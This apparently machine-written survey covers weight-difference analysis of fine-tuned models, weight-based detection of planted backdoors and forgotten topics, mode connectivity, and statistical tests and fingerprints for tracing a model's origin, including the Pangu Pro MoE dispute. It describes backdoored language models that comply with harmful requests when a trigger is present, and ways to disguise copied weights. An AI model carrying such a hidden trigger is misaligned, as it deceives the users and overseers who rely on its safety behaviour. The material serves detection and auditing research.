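Comparing two fine-tuned models by their full weights mostly measures the base model they share. Suppose fine-tuning moves each model's weights at right angles to the base weights, by a tenth of the base weights' length. If both models move in the same direction, the cosine between their full weights is 1. If they move in opposite directions, that cosine is still about 0.98, but the cosine between their differences from the base is −1.

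Dividing the size of ΔW by the size of W_base in each layer shows where training changed the network most. A singular value decomposition gives more detail. It writes ΔW as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the largest singular value first. For activations a, the layer's output changes by

ΔW a = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

so vᵢ describes which activations bring out a change, uᵢ describes what it adds to the output, and σᵢ gives its strength.

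A change is low-rank if only a few of these terms matter. LoRA adapters enforce this by design. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), adapters with 37.7 million parameters worked about as well on two language tasks as fine-tuning all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, so a low-rank change can be enough. Ordinary fine-tuning does not have to produce a low-rank change, although people often say it does. When a small language model learned a single new fact in *Behemoth* (2026), fewer than 40 of 256 directions accounted for 95% of the change.

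For larger changes, the apparent rank of ΔW depends on how it is measured. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. About 97% of the singular values of ΔW were at least a hundredth of the largest, compared with 99.6% for random noise. By that count, the change looks almost random. But its stable rank, ‖ΔW‖²_F / σ₁², was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, because the change had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

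| Training data or comparison | Share of squared size in the leading direction | Stable rank, as a fraction of full rank |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 4.2% | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia | 4.0% | 0.093 |
| Python code | 3.8% | 0.094 |
| Wikipedia with the words shuffled | 9.0% | 0.042 |
| Preferences between answers | 5.8% | 0.053 |
| Preferences, half of them swapped | 5.7% | 0.055 |
| Random noise | 0.6% | 0.436 |

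Scrambled text produced the strongest leading direction, so a strong leading direction does not show that a model has learned something useful. In the two rows on preferences, the model learned to favour one of two answers to each prompt. Randomly swapping half the labels left nothing to learn from them, yet Altaf found that ΔW had the same shape and directions as with the real labels. The test covered only one model with a modest preference strength, but it is a reason for caution when comparing differences, because two models can change in the same directions even if only one of them had meaningful labels.

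The usual way to compare two differences is the cosine between them. Its numerator is

⟨ΔW, ΔW′⟩ = Σᵢⱼ σᵢ σ′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)(vᵢ · v′ⱼ)

so a pair of directions counts only if both the inputs and the outputs match. Suppose two backdoors have the same effect on the output but respond to different triggers, with perpendicular input directions. Their differences have a cosine of 0, although their output directions are identical. For unrelated random changes to a million weights, the cosine is typically only about 0.001, so even a cosine of 0.05 is far above chance. But random noise is an easy baseline to beat, and a fairer one would be other models fine-tuned from the same base on unrelated data.

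### Finding new behaviour without the training data

Developers often release a model's weights but not the data they used for fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used ΔW to look for behaviour that fine-tuning had added. Their method needs both the base model and the fine-tuned one:

1. In every layer, compute ΔW for the matrix that produces the attention output and for the last matrix of the feed-forward block.
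2. Keep the 20 leading output directions uᵢ of each, or 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine with any token's activations.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

Only the last two steps need data. If inputs arrive in random order, the nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 inputs.

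Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on language models with planted backdoors. These models refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The table shows the share of triggered cases that the method flagged by the time the model finished its answer, and the false alarms on ordinary conversations.

| Training method and trigger | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
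| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| All weights, 45 models | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback, five models | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Their summary gives a range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the second row. They think the rate was low there because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. A trigger that occurs in ordinary conversations can become part of the normal range. They got much better results with other words.

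On the five models with poisoned feedback, an earlier detector called BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 2%. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models trained to forget a topic. Their method flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter and 95% of harmful requests, but only 36% of questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity.

These rates are for inputs to models already known to have a backdoor or a forgotten topic, so they don't measure how often a harmless model would look suspicious. The method flags anything new along its directions, so someone still has to read the flagged inputs and decide what they mean.

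Zhong and Raghunathan audited three public models this way: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each and had another language model summarise the most extreme ones for every direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. Given 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the highest count and used emoji the most, but the counts did not predict that OLMo would use emoji more than Llama.

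OLMo's training data is public, so they could check it too. They found prompts for the image generator Midjourney in about 0.1% of a sample, and three directions in OLMo concerned such prompts. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the sample, but no direction matched it. They suggest that such data may not have changed the model's behaviour. The lack of a matching direction therefore does not show that a topic was absent from training.

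### Text classifiers in separate groups

Differences between fine-tuned models can also indicate how each one generalises. Juneja and colleagues compared 100 BERT models fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, as did the BERT models that Ding and colleagues compared.

A classifier can do well on this task by checking whether the two sentences share most of their words. This shortcut fails for "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". A test set called HANS contains many such pairs. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but some did much worse than others on HANS.

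Juneja and colleagues measured the loss barrier between each pair of models, using only ordinary sentences. They found no barriers among the models that did well on HANS or among those that did badly, but there was a barrier between the two groups. They sorted the models using the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the straight line between two models. It can detect a bump even when the loss elsewhere on the line falls below that of the two models.

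The resulting groups were a much better predictor of accuracy on HANS than sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises around a single model. So ordinary sentences contained evidence about the shortcut, but finding it required testing networks between the trained ones. Plain distance between the weights behaved similarly to the convexity gap and can be computed without any sentences.

Ordinary accuracy was somewhat informative, because its distribution also differed between the groups. Longer training did not merge the groups. On a second task, recognising paraphrases, some shortcut models near the boundary moved towards the better group, while models near the centre of either group moved further into it.

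Later work on the same 100 models supports these findings. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports that none of its sharpness measures predicted how the models generalised. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst models on HANS and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, with no connecting map. Joining models from different groups caused a large loss of accuracy only when the join was in the last quarter of the network, while joining models from the same group caused almost no loss, which is further evidence that their units correspond. CKA, which compares activations, also separated the groups in the late layers when applied to ordinary sentences, which weakens the case that weights are needed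 to detect the split.

Separate groups may still share some mechanisms. In fine-tuned BERT models, *The Heuristic Core* (2024) finds that good performance on HANS depends on attention heads that also implement the shortcuts. Disabling just three of these heads made accuracy collapse on unfamiliar data.

It is also unclear how often such groups arise. Outliers were extremely rare on Juneja and colleagues' third task, judging grammar, and earlier studies of fine-tuned image classifiers had found only one group. A low barrier between models also does not show that they belong to the better group. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that transformers generalised better when they were linearly connected after matching, but Juneja and colleagues' shortcut models were well connected to each other.

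### Linear connection and shared mechanisms

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general rule that two trained networks must use different mechanisms if no symmetry of the architecture can remove the loss barrier between them. "Mechanism" here means what a network relies on in its input. Two networks have the same mechanism if the same changes to the input, such as replacing the background, leave their performance intact.

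Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, with its position revealing the correct class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, and networks trained without it relied on the picture. Reordering the units did not remove the barrier between the two kinds of network, but a curved path could avoid it.

They then took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on pictures without one. With small or medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their parents and kept relying on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks learned to ignore the box. When the box had always matched the class in the original training, a barrier and a new mechanism appeared even at small learning rates, which suggests that a large learning rate was not independently causing both changes.

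Lubana and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method to create a barrier between child and parent and to encourage similar activations whether or not a picture has the box. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate. Both methods used 2,500 pictures without boxes. In the original training, 60% of the pictures had a box.

| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
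|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place for the class | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Picture replaced, box left in place | 90.1% | 8.8% |

In the last row, the right answer is the class the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy on pictures without boxes, but only one has stopped using the box. The barrier alone did not produce this result, because the method worked properly only with both added terms.

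Lubana and colleagues proved their rule only for a simple network with one hidden layer. They call it a conjecture for other networks, though they count the results on BERT as support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also calls it a conjecture. The pair of hand-built networks that Ainsworth and colleagues used against the permutation conjecture may be a counterexample. The two networks have identical outputs, so they share a mechanism by this definition. Unless a symmetry other than reordering removes the barrier between them, the rule can hold only for networks that training is likely to find.

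Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that two models can rely on different parts of the input even when the straight line between their parameters has no barrier. For example, a linear model with squared error has no barrier between any two best solutions, whichever parts of the input they use.

### When the weight difference is misleading

A small change in the weights can have a large effect. Suppose W is a 1,000-by-1,000 rotation matrix, and fine-tuning adds uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. The change is only about 3% of the length of W. But for the input v, the change in the output is as long as the original output. The output stays the same for any input perpendicular to v. Some of N1's children likewise behaved very differently despite their nearly identical weights.

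The size of a parameter change is also a poor predictor of its effect. Altaf replaced the parameter change that further training had made to one model with random noise of the same size. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60% to 5%.

Large changes to the weights can also leave a network's function unchanged. In many image classifiers, a normalisation step after each convolution cancels the overall scale of the convolution's weights. If weight decay halves those weights, the network still computes the same function, even though ΔW is half as long as the original weights and has the same leading directions as W_base.

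The storage format can also distort small differences. Many models store each weight with only 8 significant bits, so rounding erases any update that is small enough. When Altaf first fine-tuned models in this format, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and the measured difference mostly came from rounding.

After long further training, it is less safe to assume that units still correspond. Altaf compared seven base models with their official instruction-tuned versions and found a cosine of at least 0.99 between the full weights in each pair. For versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics or code, which had trained on far more data, the cosine was between 0.20 and 0.60. If both sets of weights have the same norm, a cosine of 0.20 means that the difference between them has a larger norm than the original weights. The units may still correspond, but it is worth running a matching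 algorithm to check before interpreting the difference.

Subtracting the wrong base model can produce a difference that looks like a real fine-tuning change. The published instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model. Yet the difference between them had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the real fine-tuning change. Altaf found the likely base among the model's published intermediate checkpoints, one of which had a cosine of 0.995 with the tuned model.

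## Testing whether two models have a common origin

Altaf could find OLMo 2's likely base model because its developer had published the intermediate checkpoints. Tracing a model is harder when its developer claims to have trained it from scratch but others suspect that it began as a copy. If it did, the developer may have broken the original model's licence.

Comparing how two models behave doesn't settle whether they have a common origin. In distillation, a developer trains a new network from random weights to imitate another model's answers, so the two behave alike without sharing an origin. Long fine-tuning can also make a model behave less like its parent than an unrelated model does. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how far other models' next-token predictions diverged from those of Llama-2-7B. Code Llama, which descends from Llama-2-7B,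 diverged more than did two models trained separately from their own random weights.

### The trace of random initialisation

Before training, the hidden units in a layer differ only in their random starting weights. The architecture does not assign unit 17 a particular role, so its role depends on its own starting weights and those of the other units. A second training run with a different seed may develop a similar unit, but that unit is equally likely to be in any position, whereas in a fine-tuned copy of the first model it stays in position 17.

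Weights also tend to keep part of their original direction during further training. Llama-2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large, two unrelated weight vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. If further training reduced the cosine between a unit's old and new weights to 0.3, that would still be about 19 times the typical value for unrelated vectors, and each layer has thousands of units that could provide similar evidence. Enough training could in principle remove this similarity, but it would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

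### A test with exact p-values

Zhu and colleagues turned these facts into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are independent, which holds if the models started from independent random weights. Only the starting weights count as random, so two models with different seeds are independent even if they trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs.

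The basic version of the test has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of similarity between two models, such as the distance between their weights, where a smaller distance means a higher similarity.
2. Make T copies of the first model, each with its hidden units and the coordinates of its residual stream in a new random order. Every copy computes the same function as the original.
3. Measure how similar each copy is to the second model.
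4. Compute p = (1 + the number of copies at least as similar to the second model as the original is) / (T + 1), breaking any ties at random.

For example, suppose we make 99 copies. The original is at a distance of 40 from the second model, and the copies are at distances between 90 and 95. No copy is as close as the original, so p = 1/100, the lowest value possible with 99 copies. If four copies had been closer than the original, p would be 5/100.

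This p-value is exact because the original and its copies are equally likely results of training. Standard initialisation draws every hidden unit's weights from the same distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely. Common training algorithms such as SGD and Adam treat all the units alike, so reordering the starting weights only reorders the trained ones. If the second model is independent of the first, the original and the 99 copies are therefore equally likely to be the closest to it, and the original comes first with a probability of exactly 1/100.

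The argument works for any measure of similarity and any training data. A poor measure can make the test miss related models, but it can't raise the rate of false alarms. The argument also holds however the second model was produced, so developers can test a model from someone they don't trust. The argument would fail if the first model's training algorithm gave each unit a learning rate that depended on its position. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, satisfies only a weaker version of the condition, but Zhu and colleagues prove that this is enough.

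To reach a p-value of one in a million, we would need 999,999 copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by matching the two models' units one-to-one, using the cosines between the units' incoming weights. If one model descends from the other, each unit should match the unit with the same number in the other model. If the models are independent, every matching is equally likely.

They measure how close the matching is to the original order with Spearman's rank correlation,

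r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position and its partner's. Suppose a layer has five units, and the matching is perfect except that the last two have swapped partners. Then r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, only five have a correlation of 0.9 or more, so p is 5/120, or about 0.04. For real layers, a standard formula based on the t-distribution replaces the counting. It is an approximation, but a very close one for thousands of units, except perhaps for extremely small p-values.

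We can reorder each layer's units without affecting the other layers, so under the null hypothesis the layers' p-values are independent. Fisher's method combines them into one. For example, two p-values of 0.05 combine to about 0.017.

### Results for 21 open models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Developers trained six of them from scratch, and the other 15 descend from those six. The models form 210 pairs, 69 with a common origin and 141 without. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama-2-7B.

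| Model | Shares an origin with Llama-2-7B? | Divergence of outputs (log) | p, from distance | p, from matched weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | no | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | no | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLlama-7B | no | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | yes | −10.87 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama-7B | yes | −10.62 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma-7B | yes | −10.24 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

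With 99 copies, the distance version gave all 69 related pairs its lowest possible p-value, 0.01. Matching the weights gave every one of them a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The related pairs included Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 with 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly, as they should be. We would expect one or two of the 141 unrelated pairs to reach 0.01 by chance, so the much smaller p-values from matching are useful when there are many pairs to check.

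The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares an origin with Llama-2-70B. Its p-value against Llama-2-70B was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while two other models of the same size had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

Earlier researchers had concluded that the distance between two models' weights is an unreliable sign of common origin, because some related pairs are further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues used the same distance but compared it with the distances for reordered copies, which they suggest puts different pairs on a common scale.

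### Disguised copies and different architectures

Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat this test by reordering the copy's units after fine-tuning. The units then no longer line up with the original's, so the p-value looks like that of an unrelated model.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test for gated feed-forward layers such as SwiGLU. Each hidden unit in these layers computes two sums, passes one through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by the other. We can call the first sum the gate and the second the up value. Anyone who reorders the gates must reorder the up values in the same way, or the layer will multiply the wrong pairs.

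The test runs both models on the same text and matches their units twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values. It then measures how well the two matchings agree. Suppose someone copies a model and puts four units in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. Both matchings recover that order, so they agree perfectly, even though neither resembles the original order 1, 2, 3, 4.

This test doesn't have an exact p-value, because nobody has proved how often the two matchings agree for independent models. If two training runs learned units with very similar gates and up values, the matchings could agree without a common origin. In practice, the results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be, and all 69 related pairs scored below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

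Zhu and colleagues ran a harder check for false alarms by training two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. The test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The last value is low but still far higher than the values for related models. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so the experiment can't rule out that the units of independent models become more alike later in training.

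To simulate someone trying hard to disguise a copied model, they replaced individual feed-forward layers of Vicuna with randomly initialized ones twice as wide. They trained each new layer to reproduce the old one's outputs on random noise. The test still linked every new layer to Llama-2-7B, with values between 10⁻⁶¹⁴ and 10⁻²⁶. The weakest result was for layer 31, where the new layer reproduced the old one's outputs poorly.

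This helps catch copiers, but it also changes what the test measures. The new layers started from their own random weights, so taken alone they would count as independent under the original null hypothesis. The test still linked them to the old layers, probably because learning a layer's exact function tends to recover similar units. A low value can therefore mean that someone imitated a model layer by layer, which copies it much more closely than learning from its final answers does.

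The second test can also compare models of different sizes and show which parts they share. Meta had reported making Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the larger model's 32 blocks with each of the smaller one's 28, and counted a match when the p-value was below 10⁻⁴. Chance would produce about 0.09 matches among these 896 pairs. They found a match for all 28 of the smaller model's blocks, which implies that Meta dropped blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger one. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 blocks, they found matches for only 13. The other three probably came from blocks 24, 27 and 30 of the 8B model, because that would continue a regular pattern in the matches.

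For older designs without gated layers, such as GPT-2, the test works by training a gated layer to imitate the original layer in each model and then comparing the two imitations. A fine-tuned version of GPT-2 scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ against its parent, and the first GPT scored 0.36 against GPT-2.

Neither test can tell a parent from a child, or either of these from two siblings with a common ancestor.

### Fingerprints from weights

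Other methods compute a fingerprint, a summary of a model that should persist through further training but differ between unrelated models. Comparing fingerprints usually gives a similarity score without a p-value, so users have to choose a cut-off from experience.

HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and others published in 2024, is based on the observation that the direction of a language model's weights stays stable after pretraining, as *ImF* (2025) explains. It avoids the problem of matching units by multiplying weight matrices together. If E is the table that holds one vector per token, one of its terms is

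E W_QᵀW_K Eᵀ

This product has a row and a column for every token. Tokens have fixed names, so two models with the same vocabulary can be compared entry by entry. Rotating or reordering the residual stream changes E and the attention matrices, but these changes cancel in the product, as does an invertible map between queries and keys. Similar terms cover attention's values and outputs, and the feed-forward layers.

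The terms leave out the learned factors in the normalisation step before each layer. Zhu and colleagues showed that changing these factors while rotating the stream can disguise a copy without changing its outputs. When models were compared with Llama-2-7B, the cosine for the attention term above was 1.0 for Vicuna, between 0.09 and 0.13 for three unrelated models, and 0.08 for a disguised copy of Llama-2-7B itself. The test with two matchings still recognised the copy. The equations from Zhu and colleagues also imply that the attention term can be repaired by multiplying the factors into W_Q and W_K before computing it.

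Zhu and colleagues tried to find the rotation with least squares and reverse it. However, the best-fitting map also aligned the weights of independent models, so a good fit was not evidence of a common origin.

In 2025, Zeng and others followed HuRef with AWM ("accurate weight-matrix fingerprint"), which matches the weight matrices of two models. Matching can undo reordering, but if the search for a match fails, related models can look unrelated, as with Git Re-Basin.

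A much simpler fingerprint uses only the spread of the weights. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, take the standard deviation of the entries in each layer's query, key, value and output matrix. This gives four lists for each model, with one number per layer. They rescale each list to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and correlate it with the corresponding list from another model. They stretch the shorter list by interpolation if the models have different depths.

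Reordering units doesn't change a standard deviation, and rotation hardly changes it when the average weight is close to zero. Multiplying all the layers by the same number has no effect after rescaling. The method can't be robust to linear projection in general, although Yoon and colleagues describe it that way. For example, doubling one layer's queries and halving its keys leaves the model's outputs unchanged but alters two of the lists. Someone could give those lists almost any shape by using a different factor in each layer.

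The method recognised several documented descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that its developers built from a smaller ordinary model. Yoon and colleagues give no error rates and don't guarantee that the method works for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

More recent fingerprints use singular values, which rotation and reordering can't change. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) traces lineage this way. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares its spectral fingerprints with linear CKA, and notes that for lists with a single number per row, CKA ignores the sign of a correlation, so two models with exactly opposite profiles would get a perfect score.

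### REEF and the comparison of activations

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares activations instead of weights. The method runs both models on 200 question-and-answer samples and computes the CKA similarity between their activations, usually at layer 18. Across layers, similarity to Llama-2-7B averaged 0.96 for models derived from it and 0.24 for unrelated models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested several fingerprints on models derived from Llama-2-7B that had changed a lot. The table gives each model's similarity to Llama-2-7B, with the amount of further training in brackets.

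| Model | Flattened weights, cosine | HuRef terms | Outputs | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (370 million tokens) | 0.999 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-Llama (13 billion) | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.703 | 0.997 |
| Code Llama (500 billion) | 0.011 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.995 |
| Llemma (700 billion) | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.637 | 0.996 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B (pruned) | 0.000 | 0.351 | 1.000 | 0.968 |

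With a cut-off of 0.5, HuRef's terms would miss three of the six fine-tuned models in the full comparison. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight-based fingerprints fail after extensive fine-tuning. But Zhu and colleagues identified Code Llama and Llemma from their weights with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, so the weights still contain evidence that these scores don't detect.

Some of the low cosines may not be due to training. WizardMath, another descendant, had a cosine of 0.025 but scored 0.999 when compared using HuRef's terms. A change in vocabulary may explain this, because one extra row in the token table would shift every later number in the flattened list of parameters.

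REEF's score doesn't change when someone reorders the units, since CKA ignores their order. Zhang and colleagues report that reordering reduced the other scores almost to zero, but in their own results HuRef's terms are 0.98 for Mistral-7B and 0.99 for Qwen-1.5-7B. The score based on outputs fell to zero, which should be impossible if the reordering preserved the model's function. The test therefore seems to have changed the model more than a real disguise would.

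REEF also has CKA's small-sample bias. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a score of 0.976 for unrelated representations with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, which matches the approximation from Murphy and colleagues for random activations. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, which may be why the unrelated models in REEF's tests scored much lower. Their scores fell as the number of samples grew, as expected from the bias. Debiased CKA corrects this bias.

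CKA became popular partly because it gives high scores to networks that differ only in their random seed. This is a problem for a test of common origin, which has to tell such networks apart. REEF distinguished Llama-2-7B from OpenLlama and Amber, which have the same architecture, but they also had different training data. Two models trained on the same data from different seeds would be a harder test. The gap between related and unrelated models also depended on the choice of samples, and was about 0.8 on one dataset and 0.5 on another.

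REEF also treats influence through outputs as a form of descent. FuseLLM-7B combines Llama-2-7B with OpenLlama and MPT by merging their output distributions. Its weights are almost identical to Llama-2-7B's (cosine 0.9997) but have almost no similarity to those of the other two. Zhang and colleagues count REEF's scores of 0.67 for OpenLlama and 0.62 for MPT as correct identifications, though they would be false alarms under Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis.

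Someone might also be able to evade the test deliberately. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to lower its CKA with the original, it lost its ability to model language. But Davari and colleagues made this kind of change to an image classifier with little loss of accuracy, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a language model can't be changed this way.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

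On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on the code-sharing site GitHub. Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and then trained the result further.

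The main evidence was the spread of the attention weights, which correlated between the two models at 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, an average of 0.927. The feed-forward layers also had similar profiles. According to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost, the post's unnamed author also cited a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

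Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the claim the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab added that Pangu Pro MoE was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. On the copied code, the lab replied that its team had followed the relevant standards when referencing other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder noted that the accusing post later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

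A copyright notice shows where some of the code came from, but Huawei could have used Qwen's code with weights of its own. The claim about the weights therefore depends on the correlations, which are weaker evidence than they look.

Each correlation uses only one number per layer from each model, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar spreads. Two lists that both rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly whatever their origin. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 5) have a correlation of 0.98. An ordinary p-value treats the layers as independent observations, so it would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

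Yoon and colleagues found high correlations even between models that had not been accused of copying. Among twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, well above zero, the value expected for unrelated lists without shared trends. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, close to Pangu's average. Comparisons with documented descendants show that related models have similar profiles, but not how often unrelated models do. Measuring this would require many pairs of models known to have separate origins, like the 141 pairs that Zhu and colleagues used.

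The paper also accuses Huawei's developers of misconduct and of fabricating their technical report, claims that go well beyond its measurements. It gives the length of Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

None of this shows that Huawei's account is correct. Pangu's profile was unusually close to Qwen's in all four attention matrices, which deserves an explanation. Both models have public weights, so researchers could check whether the models' individual units match. Agreement between thousands of units in each layer would be much harder to attribute to chance than agreement between a few dozen standard deviations.
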